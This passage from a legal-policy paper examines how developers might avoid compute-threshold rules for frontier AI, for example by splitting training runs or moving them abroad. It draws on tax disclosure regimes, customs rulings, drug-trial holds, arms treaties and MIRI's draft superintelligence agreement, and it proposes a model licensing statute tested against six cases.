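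These rules work better against evasion than against avoidance. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has divided a project so that no model passes 10^26 operations. If the division works, she has no violation to report, and SB 53's special protections, which bind only frontier developers, may not apply to the company. Even if they do, the engineers, finance staff and lawyers who know about such plans are unlikely to be covered employees. A statute with an anti-avoidance rule should protect anyone who reasonably believes that an arrangement falls within that rule, even if the arrangement turns out to be lawful.

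New York's replacement text contains no whistleblower section, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general employment law. An account in National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation, apparently from an earlier version.

Paying informants could also encourage reports. The US Internal Revenue Service pays them 15 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases. The same percentage of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $150,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade someone whose stock in the company is worth far more. An AI law that relied on rewards would need larger fines or a fixed reward.

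### Reporting avoidance plans in advance

Tax authorities can find avoidance without informants by requiring taxpayers to report it. Since the early 2000s the United States has required taxpayers to disclose "reportable transactions", in categories defined by the Treasury. One category covers schemes that the Internal Revenue Service has publicly listed as avoidance. Others depend on outward signs, such as a very large loss, an adviser who insists on secrecy, or a fee that is refunded if the tax saving fails. The adviser must also report the transaction and keep a list of clients. If a taxpayer fails to disclose a listed scheme, the authority has at least a year after learning of it to reassess the tax, even if the usual deadline would have passed sooner.

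The EU adopted a similar system in 2018 in a directive known as DAC6. Advisers, or in some cases taxpayers, must report a cross-border arrangement within 30 days if it has one of several "hallmarks". Some hallmarks, such as a fee tied to the tax saved, count only if a tax advantage was a main benefit of the arrangement. Reporting is meant to tell the authorities what people are doing while they can still respond, and a reported arrangement is not necessarily abusive.

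Britain offers the clearest evidence that governments use the information. According to the OECD's 2015 report on mandatory disclosure, the tax authority had received disclosures of 2,366 tax avoidance schemes by 2013, and legislation had closed 925 of them. These figures do not establish how many schemes the duty deterred, because Britain was also tightening its tax law in other ways.

Disclosure can fail to stop a scheme. In December 2016 the US Internal Revenue Service began requiring disclosure of deals in which investors bought into land, promised not to build on it and deducted an inflated value for the promise. Promoters kept selling them for years. In 2022 the Tax Court set aside the requirement because the agency had skipped public consultation, and Congress limited the deductions a month later. An AI regulator should consult the public before it lists a pattern for disclosure, and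 it needs the power to act on what it learns.

The usual complaint is over-reporting. In *Overcoming Overdisclosure* (2009), Joshua Blank argued that heavy penalties for failing to report lead cautious taxpayers to report ordinary transactions, which can make abusive ones harder to find. Germany received roughly 27,000 reports in the first few years of DAC6, and its government counted only about two dozen arrangements that called for a change in the law. Reporting duties have also conflicted with lawyers' confidentiality. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a requirement that lawyers bound by professional secrecy notify other advisers of those advisers' duty to report.

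An AI version could be short:

> A developer must report a plan to the regulator at least 30 days before starting it if the plan would keep a model outside a limit in this Act and (a) several runs or models that share weights or will work together exceed the limit in total; (b) one company will transfer unfinished weights to another after using more than half the limit; (c) the plan replaces one that would have exceeded the limit and aims for similar capability; or (d) an adviser's or contractor's fee depends on the model staying outside the limit. An adviser or contractor who designed the plan must also report it, but need not disclose legally privileged information.

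Pattern (c) would cover an honest developer that has found a cheaper training method. Reporting would take a little staff time and reveal some of the developer's secrets, so the regulator must keep reports confidential. A report should not count as an admission, and the regulator's silence should not count as approval.

Over-reporting would be less of a problem than in tax. If 20 developers each reported ten plans a year, a small team could read all 200. But each report would also reveal less, because an AI developer usually devises a plan only for itself, while a tax promoter often sells one scheme to hundreds of clients, and a single disclosure exposes them all. The main benefit would be early notice, which would let the regulator apply an aggregation rule or order a test before the model exists.

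### Bunching below a threshold

Avoidance of a threshold can show up in statistics even when nobody reports it. If firms that would have been slightly above the threshold move slightly below it, there will be an excess of cases just under it and a shortage just over it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the cases further from the threshold and compare the number of cases near the threshold with the number the curve predicts.

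*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) applies this method to Spanish firms. Firms that reported revenue above about €6 million came under a special tax unit, which monitored them more closely but did not tax them at a higher rate. Between 1999 and 2007, far more firms than expected reported revenue just below that figure. Those that cut their reported revenue to stay below it did so by an estimated €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 percent. The effect was stronger in industries where sales leave a paper trail and closer monitoring could therefore find more. The case resembles AI regulation because the firms were avoiding scrutiny rather than a higher tax rate.

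Such a study needs thousands of firms. Suppose 20 models in a year use between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, 0.9 of them would fall less than 10 percent below the 10^26 limit. Three or more would fall there by chance about 6 percent of the time, and four or more about 1 percent. A regulator would need at least four models in that band to have much evidence that the clustering was not chance.

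Outsiders could not see an excess of models just below the limit. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so research groups such as Epoch AI estimate it from public information. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26, and errors that large would hide the excess. A regulator with accurate figures could do better if developers below the limit also had to report.

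Even a real excess would not show which firms were responsible, or distinguish split projects from smaller ones that the law allows. A regulator could reasonably use bunching to decide whether a threshold needs revision or whose plans to request, but not to penalise anyone.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how compute figures can mislead an investigator. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI's main models had previously grown with each generation, and this reversal came only weeks before California enacted SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26 operations. An investigator looking only at the figures might have suspected avoidance, but Epoch gave a commercial explanation, that OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by spending more on reinforcement learning than by attempting another very large main training run.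 OpenAI also had little legal reason to use less compute, because SB 53 was still a bill when GPT-5 came out and the model was almost certainly far above the EU's threshold. Had SB 53 already been in force, the compute estimates would have been the same, and only OpenAI's planning records could have shown why it chose the smaller run.

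## Putting the tools together in a statute or treaty

Motive is hard to prove, so a drafter should settle as many cases as possible with clauses that do not depend on it. Counting and aggregation rules therefore come early, and purpose-based clauses cover the remaining cases.

### The order of the clauses

| Order | Clause | What a developer must know to apply it | Certainty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
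| 1 | Purpose clause | Why the legislature set the limit | None directly |
| 2 | Counting rule | Its own compute records | Very little |
| 3 | Aggregation rule | Its affiliates and the history of its weights | Little within one group, more for published weights |
| 4 | Named manoeuvres | Whether its plan fits a description | Some, at the edges of each description |
| 5 | General anti-avoidance clause | How a regulator would judge the plan's aims and results | A good deal |
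| 6 | Splitting offence | Its own reasons | Little, if prosecutors must prove purpose |
| 7 | Updating power | What the limit will be when training ends | Some, but less with a long notice period |

The general clause should apply only where the precise ones do not, so that nobody has to argue about purpose when arithmetic can settle the case. If the limit is 10^26 operations and the runs of a developer's affiliates add up to 1.2 × 10^26, the developer can see from its own records that it is over. The precise clauses also make the general one easier to apply. In *Deans Knight*, the Supreme Court of Canada worked out the purpose of the loss rule partly from the provisions around it, and a court could read an AI statute in the same way.

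If a provision lists specific manoeuvres, a court may infer that the legislature meant to permit any it left out. A sentence stating that the list does not limit the general clause can prevent this. The drafter should also specify which omissions are deliberate. For instance, if the counting rule leaves out computation for safety tests, the regulator should not be able to count it under the general clause.

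Purpose clauses mostly help courts interpret a statute's words, but they can also bind officials. Kiribati's chemical weapons law (available on PacLII) requires anyone exercising a power under it to consider the country's treaty obligations and not to act inconsistently with them. A similar clause in an AI statute could let a developer challenge an order that did nothing to further the law's purpose.

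### Advance rulings

An advance ruling restores some of the certainty that a general clause takes away. American customs law has used such rulings for decades. Before shipping a product, an importer can ask Customs and Border Protection how it will classify the product, and so what duty it will charge. The agency aims to answer routine requests within 30 days, and the ruling binds the agency as long as the goods match the description. To change a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, the agency must publish the proposal and take comments for at least 30 days. The change takes effect 60 days after the agency publishes its final decision.

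An AI regulator could follow much the same procedure. The developer would describe the planned computation, the history of the weights, the companies involved and how the finished models will work together. The regulator would have 30 days to answer and could pause that period once to ask for more information. If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead under a reporting law but not under a ban. The ruling would protect the developer as long as its description was true and it followed the plan, with the computation staying within perhaps 5 percent of the planned amount. If the regulator later changed its view, the new view would apply only to runs not yet started.

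Published rulings also show everyone else where the boundary lies. American duties on some shoes depend on which material covers most of the part of the sole that touches the ground, and fabric soles can get a much lower rate than rubber ones. The customs agency's published rulings showed how much fabric was enough, and shoe companies added a thin layer of fuzzy fabric to rubber soles that wore off in use. In 2011 the United States changed the tariff so that fabric too weak for a real sole no longer counts.

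A ruling that two models behind one program count separately would be just as easy to copy. The regulator could reduce this risk by ruling only on real plans, backed by chips and a budget, and by refusing a series of slightly different requests. It could publish its reasoning in general terms after a delay. If a ruling exposed a gap, the regulator could honour it for the developer that asked and close the gap for everyone else. This would be unfair to that developer's competitors, but going back on the ruling would discourage developers from asking for rulings in future.

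### Interim stop orders

U.S. drug law lets the Food and Drug Administration stop a clinical trial before anyone is hurt. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the agency its plan and wait 30 days. If the agency raises no objection, the trial can begin. The agency can impose a "clinical hold" before or during the trial if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. Unless the danger is immediate, the agency tries to resolve the problem with the company first. It must explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and it has 30 days to answer a written request to lift one.

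The lack-of-information ground would be especially useful for AI. A regulator that could not tell whether three runs belonged to one project could halt the third without proving that they did, and the halt would last until the developer produced its records.

The standard of proof should rise with the length of the order. Reasonable grounds for suspicion could justify a 14-day halt, while a longer one would require a court to find it more likely than not that the work needs a licence. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $100 million. If it takes 100 days, that is about $1 million a day, so a 14-day halt would leave about $14 million worth of computing idle. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would not lose the work itself. If the regulator had no reasonable grounds, it should pay for the idle time.

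### Which country's law applies

A developer can also avoid a licensing requirement by working outside the law's jurisdiction. A law can base its jurisdiction on the place of sale, the place of training or the people in control.

| Basis for coverage | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer offers the model | Foreign companies want access to the market | Misses models that the developer uses only internally or offers elsewhere |
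| Where the developer trains the model | Inspectors can enter the data centre and stop the run | The developer can rent chips abroad |
| Who controls the developer | Follows the company to any data centre | The company can move its headquarters, and officials have little power abroad |

The EU AI Act mainly uses the first basis. As Yew and colleagues explain, the Act covers AI that companies place on the EU market or put into service there, AI whose output people use in the EU, and AI that EU-based organisations deploy. This scope suits product rules but is much weaker against a dangerous training run, because a developer can finish the run without offering anyone the model.

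Chemical weapons law combines jurisdiction based on territory with jurisdiction based on control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to apply its criminal law to its citizens wherever they are. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) goes further and also covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. An AI law with a similar clause would still cover a developer that moved a run to its own subsidiary abroad, but not an independent foreign company that bought the weights and hired the team.

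A statute can apply if any one of the three conditions holds. A developer based in one country that trains in a second and sells in a third might then need three licences for the same model. Governments could reduce the duplication by accepting one another's evaluations, but only for duties that are nearly identical.

### Non-circumvention in arms treaties

SALT II, signed in 1979, was a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. In Article XII, each party undertakes "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (text published by the Federation of American Scientists).

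Most of the treaty before that article consists of exact rules. Each side could have at most 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and at most 2,250 from 1981. It could test and deploy only one new type of land-based long-range missile. To prevent a government from passing off a new missile as an old one, the treaty treated a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. If one bomber could carry a certain class of missile, the treaty counted all bombers of its type as able to carry it. Later articles prohibited deliberate concealment and sent ambiguous situations to a joint commission.

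SALT II's non-circumvention clause was vague. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had been more specific, forbidding each side to transfer its missile defences to other states or deploy them outside its territory. The SALT II negotiators apparently considered separate articles on circumvention and transfer, judging by the table of contents in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975). The final treaty has only the general clause. America's NATO allies worried that the clause would block the sharing of cruise-missile technology, and the United States assured them that existing cooperation would continue.

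The clause never had a full test. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty remained unratified. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, until a side made clear that it would not join, it still had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But no court was available to decide whether a missile transfer was circumvention. Between rival governments, such a clause mainly supports a diplomatic complaint, so drafters have to rely mostly on exact rules.

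#### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a more useful general clause. Article II (also on PacLII) counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty also lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection, but the ban does not depend on the lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the lists did not include any Novichok agents. The ban applied anyway, and governments added Novichok agents to the lists in changes that took effect in 2020.

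The words "types and quantities" let an inspector judge purpose from physical facts. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, apply this test to tear gas, whose status was in dispute. They argue that the test covers tear gas because it is a toxic chemical like any other. The treaty permits police to hold it for riots, but a government that filled artillery shells with it would have trouble justifying the shells as police equipment.

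The same test could work for AI chips. Suppose a company declares that it uses a data centre only to run finished models for 10,000 customers. If the data centre has enough chips to serve 10 million, linked by the fast connections that training needs but running a model usually doesn't, neither the type nor the quantity of chips fits the declared purpose. The test works badly for the models themselves, because the same weights can help a chemist develop a medicine or a poison.

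### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full treaty text as an illustration for negotiators to improve. It would put the United States and China in charge. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its drafters were not well versed in international law.

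The draft has three compute limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves unchanged:

- **10^22 FLOP.** Above this, a government must report a run before it starts and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **10^23 FLOP.** This is the most that anyone may use in a post-training run, meaning training after the main run. All further training of models that predate the agreement counts as post-training.
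- **10^24 FLOP.** Above this, the draft prohibits training runs altogether, apart from exceptions for activities that officials consider safe, such as work on self-driving cars.

The highest limit is deliberately below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The count is either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower it by changing numerical precision.

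The draft supports its limits on training with a limit on hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A developer that hides a training run in small clusters therefore has to wait a long time or connect many of them. The draft also bars governments from rotating small sets of chips among sites to evade monitoring, or breaking up a large cluster so that it no longer counts as one.

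The draft restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and it forbids governments from funding, hosting or assisting prohibited research. Scher and colleagues illustrate the second rule with the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for its part.

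#### Gaps in the draft

The draft has no general non-circumvention clause, and its compute limits, as worded, apply to each run rather than to all training of the same weights. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then carry out five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The model would have taken 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, although no run exceeded its limit. Inspectors would have to approve all six runs and could refuse, but the text does not require them to consider the total. They would not be told about runs below 10^22 FLOP. A sentence counting all training on the same weights toward the limits would close this gap.

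Article II treats all unauthorised work over the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so an enforcer would not have to prove motive. This presumption is practical, but the article does not let a developer show that it made an honest mistake. The enforcement measures range from sanctions to military action as a last resort. The presumption should be enough to stop a training run at once, but a government should be able to rebut it before other countries act against its country.

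Two of the procedures could also fail when governments need them. The agreement's technical head can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore restore a looser limit by withholding its vote. A tighter limit should stay in force until both agree to loosen it, though this would give one official a great deal of power. Inspections of suspected sites also need the agreement of both governments, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes against it.

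The draft has versions of both devices for acting in advance, but without the safeguards in customs and drug law. Officials can pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft sets no time limit on the pause and provides no appeal. Officials must also answer questions about which research is restricted, but the draft sets no deadline and does not make the answers binding.

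Developers can also avoid the agreement by working in countries that haven't joined it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that worldwide membership is unnecessary if members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible while only a few companies can make such chips, but those controls wouldn't cover chips already in non-member countries.

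### A short statute and six cases

These clauses follow the same order as the table of layers, for a law that requires a licence above 10^26 operations:

> 1. The purpose of this Act is to ensure that independent evaluators test any system as capable as the most advanced models before anyone uses or releases it. Courts and the regulator must apply the Act with that purpose in mind.
>
> 2. Nobody may train a model past 10^26 operations without a licence. The total includes all earlier training of the same weights, by anyone, and all computation the developer or its affiliates used to generate training data.
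>
> 3. A person and its affiliates count as one person. Someone who adds less than 10^24 operations to another person's published model needs no licence, but the addition still counts towards later totals.
>
> 4. A model also needs a licence if its developer trained it mainly on the outputs of a model past the limit, knew or had reason to know this, and used more than 10^25 operations, including those used to generate the outputs.
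>
> 5. The regulator may require a licence for any system that performs as well as a licensed model in the regulator's tests, whatever the system's total or the developer's reasons. The duty begins when the regulator notifies the developer.
>
> 6. The regulator may disregard an arrangement that keeps work outside sections 2 to 4 if this was one of the arrangement's main purposes and its result defeats section 1. This does not apply to a method that needs less total computation, counting the training of any earlier model it draws on. Section 4 does not limit this section.
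>
> 7. A person commits an offence by dividing or concealing work so that this Act will not apply, if the person would not have done so otherwise and did not first describe the plan in full to the regulator.
>
> 8. A developer must notify the regulator 30 days before starting work that will take a model's total past 10^25 operations, unless section 3 exempts the work from a licence. The developer may ask for a binding ruling on the plan.
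>
> 9. The regulator may halt work for 14 days if it reasonably suspects that the work needs a licence and has none, or if the developer has not given it enough information to tell. A court may extend the halt if the work more likely than not needs a licence.
>
> 10. This Act applies to training in this country, to models offered to users here, and to training anywhere by a person based here or controlled by such a person.
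>
> 11. The regulator must review the numbers in this Act every year. It may change them with 90 days' notice, or immediately for up to 30 days if delay would be dangerous.

Six developers or groups of developers test the clauses:

- Three affiliates train the same weights in turn, each using 4 × 10^25 operations.
- Someone publishes a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, and three unrelated companies each add 1.2 × 10^25, building on one another's work.
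- A developer keeps a licensed teacher model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for internal use. It spends 1.5 × 10^25 having the teacher write training data and 10^24 training a small student model on it.
- A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and runs it with 1,000 times the usual inference compute, so that it matches a licensed model.
- A developer finds a cheaper method and reaches the same capability with 9.5 × 10^25 operations. It never considers the limit.
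- A developer has its foreign subsidiary carry out a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in a country that has no limit.

| Case | Clause that applies | What the regulator must prove | Does the remedy come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run split among affiliates | Sections 2 and 3 | Common control and the history of the weights | Yes, before the third run passes the limit |
| Chain of modifications | Section 2, against the third company | The running total | Yes, if the records passed on with the weights are accurate |
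| Unreleased teacher, small student | Section 4 | Where the training data came from, and the developer's knowledge | Yes, if the developer gives notice; otherwise perhaps not |
| Compute moved to inference | Section 5 | Performance at the highest inference setting | Only if the regulator tests the system before release |
| Cheaper method, no avoidance purpose | Section 5; no penalty | Performance alone | Only if the regulator tests the model before release |
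| Run moved abroad | Sections 2 and 10 | Control of the subsidiary | Yes, if the parent obeys an order to stop |

None of the six cases needs the general clause in section 6, which covers arrangements that nobody has listed, such as two separate models that work as one system. The offence in section 7 could also apply to the affiliates and the foreign subsidiary if a prosecutor showed that the developer acted to escape the limit.

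Section 5 treats the inference case and the more efficient method the same way because the systems are equally capable. But the section works only if the regulator knows which models to test. Both developers pass 10^25 operations, so the regulator is notified before training starts and can plan a test. If an even more efficient method needed only 9 × 10^24 operations, the regulator would not be notified. The annual review would have to lower the notice threshold before that happened.

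The chain of modifications is harder on honest companies than the other cases are, because only the third company needs a licence, though it adds no more than either of the first two. If it doubts the total in the records it received, it can ask for a ruling before training.

The regulator can order the parent to stop its subsidiary's foreign run, but no wording can let it enter the foreign data centre to check that the run has stopped. If the foreign company were independent, the statute would apply only when the company offered the model to users in the regulator's country.

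### From a reporting duty to a permanent ban

How much suspicion should be enough for the regulator to act depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that p is the probability that a project falls within the law, M the cost of missing one that does, and F the cost of acting against one that doesn't. On average, acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means when p is greater than F / (F + M).

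For a duty to file a report, missed and unnecessary reports both do little harm. If a missed report is three times as harmful as an unnecessary one, the regulator should ask for the report whenever p is above 25 percent. A broad general clause is reasonable for this kind of duty. Penalties should be low at first, and the regulator can let developers correct an honest omission.

A permanent ban on dangerous systems changes the calculation. Barnett argues that governments have to act before training, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a finished model is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false finding, a regulator following the formula should act whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. Few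 large projects could show that their risk was below that level, so the regulator would stop nearly all lawful research.

Temporary orders reduce this problem because they lower F. If a permanent prohibition would cost a lawful project $100 million and a 14-day halt would cost it $14 million, the regulator can justify the halt on much weaker evidence, then use the time to investigate. A ban should therefore allow quick, short halts but require a higher standard of proof for permanent prohibitions.

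A ban also depends much more on precise clauses and prior approval than a reporting law, because a general clause usually takes effect too late. The legislature should set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for counting errors and unforeseen techniques. The buffer in MIRI's draft may not last long. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would therefore need only 10^22, the level at which reporting starts, after about four years at the lowest rate or less than 14 months at the highest.

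This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, even if the researcher isn't trying to avoid the limit. The licensing statute above does not penalise the developer with the more efficient method, but that developer could be breaking the law under such a ban. If the aim is to keep a capability from existing at all, drafters have to remove the exception for efficient methods in section 6.

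The burden falls on researchers who never intended to build a dangerous system. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general capability. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether their work will do so. The team behind the transformer, the design that most language models now use, tested it mainly on translation in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. If their ban had been in force, officials would have had to recognise the importance of a translation method before its inventors did, or stop many harmless projects to be sure of stopping that one.

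A permanent ban therefore needs stronger safeguards for honest researchers than a reporting law does. They should be able to get a binding ruling on their project within weeks, appeal to someone outside the agency that stopped them, and resume if new tests show the danger was not real. The ban should also come up for review on a fixed date. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years, but suggests that this interval may be too long for a field that changes quickly.
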